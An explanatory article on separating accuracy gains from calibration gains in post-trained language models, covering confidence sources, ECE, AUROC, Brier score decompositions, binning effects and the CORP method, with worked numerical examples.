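# Separating accuracy gains from calibration gains in post-trained language models

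## Confidence in language models and the stages of post-training

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. This phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, which teaches the model to follow instructions, write what people prefer and solve problems. A model's confidence in an answer is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. Post-training changes both the answers and the confidence, and one can improve without the other.

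Suppose a base model is asked which planet has the shortest day, with the options Earth, Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune. It puts probability 0.45 on Saturn and 0.40 on Jupiter, while its post-trained version puts 0.95 on Jupiter (these numbers are invented). Post-training has changed the answer from wrong to right, since Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours and Saturn takes a little longer. It has also raised the model's confidence in its answer from 0.45 to 0.95. One question can't show whether 0.95 is well calibrated, because that depends on how often the post-trained model is right when it gives 0.95. The models may also differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which again shows only over many questions. If the post-trained model puts about 0.95 on every answer, its confidence doesn't help identify its errors, whereas the base model's confidence may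 have been higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

The two numbers in the example also belong to different answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that when the base and post-trained models disagree, the base model's confidence is in its own answer, so it tends to understate how often the post-trained model is right.

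### What each stage trains for

The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models in the usual sequence, taking a base model through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It released the training data and the model as it stood after each stage, so researchers can compare one stage with the next.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the tokens of example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, now on pairs of prompts and responses (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

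Preference tuning trains a model on judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 Think used about 200,000 pairs.

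Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems whose answers a fixed rule can check, and makes responses that pass the check more probable. Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts at this stage. Some were general chat prompts, which have no such rule, so the reinforcement learning that produced the last checkpoint did not rely only on checkable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, skipping the other two stages, which helps isolate its effect.

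Pretraining and SFT score the probability that the model gives to each token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why a base model's probabilities can be calibrated. If a base model puts 0.7 on its top answer to each of many questions but is right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from those answers would lower its training loss, and pretraining should find an improvement that simple. They prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such easy improvements. The claim that pretraining finds them rests on weaker proofs and on experiments, and they expect it to fail when the model cannot predict early on which answer its response will reach. Plain RLVR gives no comparable incentive, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

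### Four sources of confidence

The oldest source of confidence scores is the **probability of the answer token**. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, labelled the options of a question with letters and read the probability of each letter. This works because each option is then a single token. Free-form answers are harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. If those three have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the model puts 0.95 on the answer but only 0.5 on its most likely wording. Researchers commonly average over the tokens of the response instead. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, take the ordinary mean of the token probabilities, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer,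 Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean. Averaging removes the penalty on long answers, but the result still applies to only one wording.

**P(True)**, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, uses a second prompt to measure confidence. After answering a question, the model receives the question and its answer in a new prompt and judges whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability of the token for "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a version in which the second prompt contains the model's whole response, including its reasoning.

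Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. The model gives this **stated confidence** with its answer or in reply to a later question, usually as a number from 0 to 100, which researchers then divide by 100. Some researchers ask for words instead. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and mapped them to equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that it is also closest to what users rely on, since they see only the text.

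The last source is **agreement among repeated samples**. Nakkiran and colleagues draw many responses to the same question, have another model reduce each to a short answer, and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven of ten responses reduce to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. This method avoids treating different wordings of an answer as different answers, but it requires running the model many times.

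### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 should be correct. A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated by grouping its answers into bins by confidence and plotting each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

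Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of bin − confidence of bin|

Here is an invented model with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
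| 0.7 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned and which ones are counted. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in ten bins and, for multiple-choice questions, counted only the most likely option. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and describe their ECE as covering all four options. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

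AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model has two right answers, at 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones, at 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means perfect separation. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.64.

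Three more invented models, each with 100 answers, show how far these measures can come apart.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: confidence 0.6 on 90 right answers, 0.5 on 10 wrong ones | 90% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| B: confidence 0.7 on every answer, 70 of them right | 70% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| C: confidence 0.9 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.5 on the other 50 (25 right) | 70% | 0.00 | 0.74 |

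Model A is accurate but badly calibrated, because its confidence is far too low for its success rate. Its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, so a user who knew this could catch every error. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose between answers. Model C has the same accuracy and ECE as Model B, but a user who accepts only its answers at 0.9 confidence will be right nine times in ten.

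AUROC is also limited, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence that Model C gives leaves its AUROC at 0.74 but raises its ECE from 0 to 0.35. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that methods for training better confidence can improve one measure while worsening the other. ECE and AUROC are only proxies for reliability and resolution, which one can separate exactly by decomposing a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong).

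### Why the sources disagree

The four sources measure different things, so one model can look well calibrated by one of them and badly calibrated by another. Tan and colleagues measured OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, after each stage of post-training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| ECE on TriviaQA | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
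| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |

Calibration appears to get worse at each step after SFT when measured only by token probabilities, but appears to improve when measured only by the confidence models state. Tan and colleagues attribute the unsteadiness of stated confidence to its dependence on how well a model follows instructions. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

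Token probability also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang tested this with five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and the judgment of whether it was right fixed, and changed only the prompt that preceded the answer when they measured token probability. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed how the answers ranked as well as their average confidence. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, so it predicted correctness better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. A paper that reports "token confidence" without giving the prompt therefore omits a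 detail that can determine its result.

P(True) and stated confidence have a similar weakness, in that both depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Across six models, P(True) was 0.158 higher on average and stated confidence was 0.181 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

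Agreement among samples fails in a different way, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement on 100 TriviaQA questions for two model families. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. The samples unanimously supported six of the two models' 17 combined errors. Seventeen errors are very few to draw conclusions from, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to agreement because three samples allow only four levels of it, which produces many ties. The ranking is less clear on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports results for GPT-4.1 mini, by now an old model, on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Agreement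 correlated best with correctness, while stated confidence did best at deciding which answers to drop first, but the margins of error were wide enough to cover all the differences.

Post-training may widen the gap between the probabilities a model states and how often it gives each answer when sampled. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could produce random draws from a given distribution. An instruction-tuned model could state the right probabilities to within 0.10 on all five tasks, but its draws did not follow them. The experimenters then added the weight changes from instruction tuning to a Qwen2.5 base model, a quarter at a time. The distance between the draws and the target (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap) grew at every step, from 0.198 for the base model to 0.459 for the fully tuned one. If the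 same happens with factual questions, a post-trained model could state a sensible 70% confidence in an answer and still give that answer nearly every time. This is a guess, since the experiment did not test factual questions.

### Which part improved

Published results rarely let readers separate changes in accuracy from changes in calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found capability scores for all nine but calibration results for none.

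Post-training can improve a model's accuracy while worsening its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the base and post-trained versions of six models the same multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to the answer tokens. All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated after post-training. For Qwen3 4B, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.0%, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

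Accuracy and calibration can also seem to improve together. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports results for RLVR on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The starting model was OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and confidence was the number the model stated. Accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7% and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38, most likely because the stated confidence stayed near 1.0 while accuracy rose toward it. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 1.0 would also have an ECE of 0.38 at 61.7% accuracy, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The trained model's AUROC was 0.51, down from 0.55, so its confidence had become, if anything, slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

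When a post-trained model scores better, its answers may have improved, its confidence may match its success rate more closely, or its confidence may better separate right answers from wrong ones.

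## How a proper score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It combines calibration with separation, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published an identity that splits the two exactly.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

The score comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster who knows how the grading works may forecast whatever earns the best grade instead of what they expect to happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that gives no reason to do so. In his example a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.095, while a probability of 0.3 on every occasion would have scored 0.21. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain,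 so his own figures are twice as large.)

Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is right with probability *q* but states *p*. If the answer is right the penalty is (1 − p)², and if it is wrong the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use this algebra in *Foresight Arena* to prove that the score is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is best only when the forecaster reports its true belief. The stated probability p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1.

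A score can look sensible and still reward overconfidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without the square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

### Murphy's identity

We group the answers by confidence, so that every answer in group *k* has the same confidence p_k and no two groups share a confidence. Group *k* holds a share w_k of all the answers, and a fraction a_k of the group's answers are right. The overall accuracy is *a*.

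Within a group, a fraction a_k of the answers get the penalty (1 − p_k)² and the rest get p_k². This is the expression from the proof above with a_k in place of q, so the group's mean penalty is (p_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). Averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − a_k)² + Σ w_k a_k(1 − a_k)

The first sum is the reliability term. It measures how far confidence lies from the success rate, so lower is better, despite the name.

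The second sum equals a − Σ w_k a_k², because the group success rates average to a. For the same reason, the spread of those rates around a is Σ w_k (a_k − a)² = Σ w_k a_k² − a². Substituting one into the other turns the second sum into a(1 − a) − Σ w_k (a_k − a)², and the full identity is

Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − a_k)² − Σ w_k (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Resolution is high when the groups have very different success rates. The uncertainty term is the score of always forecasting the overall rate. In meteorology it depends only on the weather, but here it depends on the model's own accuracy.

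In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert reaches the same result by comparing three sets of forecasts: the model's own confidences, the recalibrated ones (each p_k replaced by a_k) and the constant a. Reliability is how much recalibrating would lower the model's score. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant one. This reading gives each term a practical meaning and also works for scores that don't involve the squared distances above.

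### A worked example

In an example set of 100 answers, half have confidence 0.9, and 80% of those are right. The other half have confidence 0.5, and 40% of those are right. Overall accuracy is 60%.

- Reliability: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01
- Resolution: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04
- Uncertainty: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. Adding up the 100 squared errors directly gives the same number.

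Now suppose that training sharpens the model, meaning it puts more probability on its top answers. The answers stay the same, but the confidences rise from 0.9 to 0.99 and from 0.5 to 0.8. The reliability term becomes 0.5 × 0.19² + 0.5 × 0.4², or about 0.098. Resolution stays at 0.04 because the two groups still contain the same answers, and uncertainty stays at 0.24. The Brier score rises to about 0.298.

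That is worse than the 0.24 the model would get by giving every answer a confidence of 0.6. But confidences with a poor Brier score can still be useful. The sharpened confidences distinguish the better group from the worse one exactly as well as before, and a user who knew the two success rates could lower the score to 0.20 by replacing 0.99 with 0.8 and 0.8 with 0.4.

This also happens with real forecasts. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) scored four ways of forecasting rain a day ahead at Niamey in Niger. The European weather centre's ensemble system, which they describe as world-leading, scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. It separated wet days from dry ones better than two of its three rivals, but its miscalibration raised its score by more than this ability lowered it.

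### The general form and the log score

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended Murphy's identity from squared error to every strictly proper score. The extended identity also covers forecasts over more than two outcomes, such as the four options of a multiple-choice question. DeGroot and Fienberg had found the two-outcome case in 1982.

Write S(p, q) for the expected score of stating p when the true probability is q. Two quantities follow from it. The entropy e(q) = S(q, q) is the expected score of an honest and fully informed forecaster. The divergence d(p, q) = S(p, q) − e(q) is the extra cost of stating p instead. The decomposition is then

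expected score = Σ w_k d(p_k, a_k) − Σ w_k d(a, a_k) + e(a)

with reliability, resolution and uncertainty in the same order as before. For the Brier score, d(p, q) is (p − q)² and e(q) is q(1 − q), which gives back Murphy's formula.

The log score is the other common choice. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This is also the loss that pretraining minimizes, token by token. Its entropy and divergence are those of information theory:

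e(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

d(p, q) = q ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The worked example comes out as follows under both scores.

| Score and confidences | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Brier, 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.098 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.298 |
| Log, 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.086 | 0.673 | 0.619 |
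| Log, 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.405 | 0.086 | 0.673 | 0.992 |

Sharpening hurt only the reliability term under both scores, but the group that contributes most to that term differs. Under the Brier score, the group at confidence 0.8 accounts for 0.080 of the 0.098, because its confidence is 0.4 too high. Under the log score, the group at 0.99 contributes slightly more than the group at 0.8 (0.214 against 0.191), although its confidence is only 0.19 too high. The log score heavily penalizes wrong answers given with near-certainty, and a single wrong answer at confidence 1 makes the whole score infinite. Reliability terms from different scores are therefore not comparable, even on the same answers.

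### Refinement and grouping loss

Perfect recalibration removes the reliability term and leaves uncertainty minus resolution, which is 0.20 in the worked example. This remainder is called the refinement loss, after a way of comparing calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if A's forecasts average to B's forecast within each group of cases where B gives the same forecast. For example, a calibrated model that assigns 0.8 to half its answers and 0.4 to the rest is more refined than one that always assigns 0.6, because the first model's forecasts average 0.6.

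Bröcker uses sufficiency to extend the comparison to uncalibrated forecasts. One forecast is sufficient for another if someone who sees only the first could imitate the second, adding random noise if necessary, and match its statistical relationship with the outcomes. He proves that a sufficient forecast never has lower resolution than the other under any strictly proper score, though its total score can still be worse. For example, the sharpened confidences of 0.99 and 0.8 are sufficient for a constant 0.6, since anyone can ignore them and say 0.6, but they get a worse score, 0.298 against 0.24. When neither forecast is sufficient for the other, he expects that the ranking may depend on the choice of score.

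Kull and Flach split the refinement loss further in 2015. A group of answers with the same confidence may contain some that are very likely right and others that are very likely wrong. Calibration doesn't reveal this because it depends only on the group's average. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 0.6 risk of cancer to a group of patients. 60% of the group have cancer, but the rate could be 100% in one half and 20% in the other, which would make 0.6 a poor estimate for every patient.

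If *q* is the probability that a particular answer is right, given everything in the question and the answer, the expected Brier score is the sum of three averages:

- Calibration loss, the average of (p_k − a_k)², which is the reliability term again
- Grouping loss, the average of (a_k − q)², which measures the differences hidden inside groups
- Irreducible loss, the average of q(1 − q), which remains even for someone who knows every q

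In the cancer example with two equal subgroups, the grouping loss of 0.16 and the irreducible loss of 0.08 add up to 0.24, the refinement loss of a constant forecast of 0.6. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, extend the split to all proper scores. Under the log score, the grouping loss is the information about correctness that is in the question but not in the confidence.

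They also point out that whether a loss is irreducible depends on the information one allows. If a language model always gives the same answer to the same question, and the question has one right answer, then q is 0 or 1 and there is no irreducible loss. In principle, all of the refinement loss is then grouping loss, though there may be no known way to recover it.

Nobody observes q, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to find a lower bound on the grouping loss. Their method divides answers with the same confidence into subgroups by some visible feature and measures how far the success rates differ. Suppose the 50 answers at confidence 0.5 in the worked example consist of 25 about geography, of which 15 are right, and 25 about chemistry, of which 5 are right. The success rates are 60% and 20%, compared with 40% overall, so the grouping loss is at least 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. It is higher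 if the chance of being right also varies within each subject. A model that gave the two subjects different confidences, matching their success rates, would raise its resolution from 0.04 to 0.06. No function of the old confidence could separate the subjects, because the old confidence is 0.5 for both.

### Resolution ignores direction

Resolution is calculated from the groups' success rates, and the confidences affect it only by determining which answers are grouped together. Suppose the model in the worked example swapped its confidences, giving 0.5 to the answers that are right 80% of the time and 0.9 to those that are right 40% of the time. Resolution would still be 0.04. The Brier score would rise to 0.37, entirely because the reliability term would increase from 0.01 to 0.17.

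High resolution does not guarantee that higher confidence means a better answer. A model can have high resolution even if its low-confidence answers are more often correct than its high-confidence ones. This is reasonable if one thinks of resolution as what recalibration could recover, since someone with labeled data would notice the pattern and reverse the scale. A user without such data would trust the wrong answers.

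AUROC does depend on direction. It is 0.71 for the original confidences and 0.29 for the reversed ones. Sharpening keeps the confidences in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.71.

AUROC and resolution can rank two models differently even when success rates rise with confidence. One such pair is the model in the worked example and a second model that is also right on 60 of 100 answers. The second model gives low confidence to 15 answers, all wrong, and the same higher confidence to the other 85.

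| Model | AUROC | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 50, right 80% and 40% of the time | 0.71 | 0.040 |
| 15 answers, all wrong, and 85 answers, 60 of them right | 0.69 | 0.064 |

The second model has the lower AUROC because most of its right-wrong pairs are ties, but it has the higher resolution because it isolates a group whose success rate is very far from 60%. For two answers drawn at random, resolution is half the average *squared* difference between their groups' success rates. AUROC exceeds 0.5 by an amount proportional to the average *absolute* difference, so it gives less weight to extreme groups.

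Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, prefer the component of a proper score to AUROC for this purpose. They draw on David Hand, who showed that AUROC is equivalent to averaging the loss from classification errors over a range of trade-offs between the two kinds of error. The model's own scores determine the weight of each trade-off, so AUROC evaluates two models by different standards. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, add that AUROC need not be proper. AUROC is still useful for measuring how a model ranks pairs of answers, but a gain of 0.02 in AUROC does not correspond to any fixed gain in resolution.

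### Why ECE is not a proper score

A proper score penalizes each answer according to its own confidence and outcome. ECE compares averages over bins, so the effect of one answer's confidence depends on the other answers in its bin. A model can therefore lower its ECE by misreporting its confidence. Suppose a model has given ten answers at confidence 0.7 and eight were right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. Its next answer has a 0.2 probability of being right. Stating 0.7 would lower the bin's expected accuracy to about 0.75 and shrink the gap, while honestly stating 0.2 would leave the gap unchanged.

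ECE also does not measure lost information, which a proper score penalizes. Replacing every confidence in the worked example with 0.6 lowers ECE from 0.10 to zero but raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, because the loss of resolution outweighs the gain in reliability.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this trick on an image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that accuracy as its confidence for each of 40,000 others. They compared the result with temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides the classifier's raw scores by a single fitted constant.

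| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| After temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| One constant for all images | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The constant does easily better if only accuracy and ECE are considered. The proper scores increase, which shows that it is worse, but the size of the increase is partly an artifact. Chidambaram and Ge scored all 1,000 categories and spread the leftover probability evenly over the 999 that the classifier had not chosen, which also discards information about the runners-up. AUROC would also reveal the constant's flaw. Chidambaram and Ge note that several influential papers on calibration, including early work on question answering by language models, reported only accuracy and ECE.

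### Estimating the terms from data

The Brier score is an average over answers, so it is easy to estimate. Splitting it requires the success rate at each level of confidence, which is hard to estimate when almost every answer has its own confidence, as is usual with token probabilities. The standard approach is to group nearby confidences into bins. A ten-point rating doesn't need binning because it has at most ten levels. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings from 12 language models and used Murphy's identity to compare stated confidence with ratings of effort and ability.

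Wide bins hide miscalibration. If a bin contains both overconfident and underconfident answers, the errors cancel and the reliability term comes out too low. Wide bins also hide differences in success rate, which makes resolution too low and, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove, the grouping loss too high.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. With few answers in a bin, luck moves the observed success rate away from the true one. In a bin of n_k answers the squared error this causes averages a_k(1 − a_k) ÷ n_k. Weighting each bin by its share of the N answers and adding them up inflates the reliability term by

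Σ a_k(1 − a_k) ÷ N

For 100 answers in ten bins, with a_k(1 − a_k) around 0.2 in each, the reliability term is inflated by 0.02, twice its true value in the worked example. Resolution rises by nearly the same amount, so the inflation doesn't show in the total. If every answer has its own bin, each bin has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%. Resolution then equals the uncertainty term, which suggests perfect separation, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score.

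Even a small change in the number of bins can alter a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew diagrams for one of the Niamey forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different curves. They had only 86 forecasts, fewer than most language model tests contain, but other researchers have found similar instability in numerical measures of calibration on large datasets.

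#### The residual from variation within bins

Binning has a further effect: the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out the missing part. The full sum is

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − C

where V is the average variance of the confidences within bins and C is twice their average covariance with the outcomes. If every bin contains a single confidence value, both are zero.

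Putting all 100 answers of the worked example into one bin shows the effect. The average confidence is 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.6, so reliability is 0.01, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.24. These three terms combine to 0.25, but the Brier score is 0.21. V and C account for the difference. The confidences lie 0.2 above or below their mean, so V = 0.04, and they rise with the success rate, which gives C = 0.08. Adding V and subtracting C gives 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.21. In a test on 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three usual terms overestimated the Brier score by up to 25% with few bins.

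Researchers disagree about where to put the residual. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution, which restores the correct value of 0.04 in the one-bin example. Siegert includes it in reliability, computed as the difference between the scores of the original and recalibrated forecasts. In the one-bin example, that would make reliability negative, at −0.03. Siegert avoids this by keeping the original forecasts whenever the attempted recalibration makes them worse.

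The recalibration method matters more than the residual in Siegert's data, 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the last. The reliability term was 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a smooth logistic curve. Resolution fell from 0.125 to 0.113, because the difference between the two terms must stay the same. If a paper reports a reliability term without the recalibration method, readers can't tell whether another method would have changed it by a factor of two.

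#### The bin-free method

Dimitriadis and colleagues determine the groups from the data. Their method, CORP, uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve assuming only that the success rate never falls as confidence rises. The algorithm sorts the answers by confidence and starts with one group for each distinct confidence value. Whenever a group has a higher success rate than the group with the next-highest confidence, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their joint rate. It repeats this until the success rate no longer falls between any two neighboring groups.

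In an example with five answers, the confidences are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth answers are right. The success rates start as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second is higher than the third, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The Brier score is 0.15 with the original confidences, 0.10 with the fitted ones and 0.24 with a constant confidence of 0.6. The miscalibration term is therefore 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and the discrimination term is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14.

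These two terms correspond to reliability and resolution. They are never negative, and together with the uncertainty term they decompose the score exactly. They equal Murphy's terms whenever the success rates in the original groups rise with confidence. If the rates fall, the two methods give different values. For the reversed model above, the algorithm merges both groups at 0.6, so the discrimination term is 0, while Murphy's resolution is 0.04. CORP therefore doesn't count separation in the wrong direction as discrimination, which is usually what a user of confidence scores would want.

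Removing the bins also removes an arbitrary choice that can stop the estimate from converging. With a fixed number of bins, the estimated curve generally stays wrong however much data there is. If the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, the squared error shrinks as fast as it does under CORP, but in simulations CORP had the smallest error at every sample size. CORP does not remove the small-sample bias. Five answers are too few to establish the strong discrimination that the example above seems to show. Even a calibrated model will have a positive miscalibration term in almost any finite sample, because the algorithm fits the curve to the same outcomes used to compute the score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the curve on separate data.

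In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied CORP to small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and predict whether a passage answers a question. They trained one classifier on data that included unhelpful passages. For the other, they deleted those passages and left only the questions. With Qwen2.5 7B on a standard reading test, the first classifier had a Brier score of 0.088 and the second 0.106 after the same recalibration procedure. Their discrimination terms were 0.167 and 0.152, which accounts for 0.015 of the 0.018 difference, while their miscalibration terms differed by only 0.002. The first classifier's better score therefore came mostly from better discrimination, which could not be determined from the Brier scores alone.

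#### Smooth calibration error

ECE has another defect, which appears even with unlimited data: a tiny change in the forecasts can produce a large change in the measure. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time has an ECE of 0. If the confidence of each right answer rises to 0.501 and that of each wrong answer falls to 0.499, ECE computed without bins jumps to 0.499, because answers at 0.501 are always right and answers at 0.499 are always wrong.

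Smooth calibration error avoids this. It multiplies each answer's gap (outcome minus confidence) by a weight that depends on the confidence, averages the results, and reports the largest average that any permitted weights can produce. The weights must lie between −1 and 1, and the weights at two confidences may differ by no more than the confidences do. In the example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the error is about 0.0005. A related measure, SmoothECE, averages the gaps of neighboring answers using a smooth curve instead of bins.

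Both are more stable than binned ECE, but they still measure only calibration. In the constant-confidence experiment, SmoothECE was 0.002, the same as ECE, so it also didn't detect the loss of information. Neither equals the reliability term, so subtracting either from a Brier score doesn't isolate resolution.

#### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much a number would vary from one sample to another. It draws answers at random from the test, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recomputes the terms. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results for each term form an interval.

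In a comparison of a model before and after training, each draw should include both models' answers to the same questions. Hard questions then affect both models alike, which usually narrows the interval for the difference. Related questions should also stay together. Zhang and colleagues had several questions about each article, so they treated the article as the unit and checked their intervals by resampling whole articles. Treating the questions as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were. They held the trained classifiers and recalibration curves fixed, so their intervals do not cover the variation that retraining would add.

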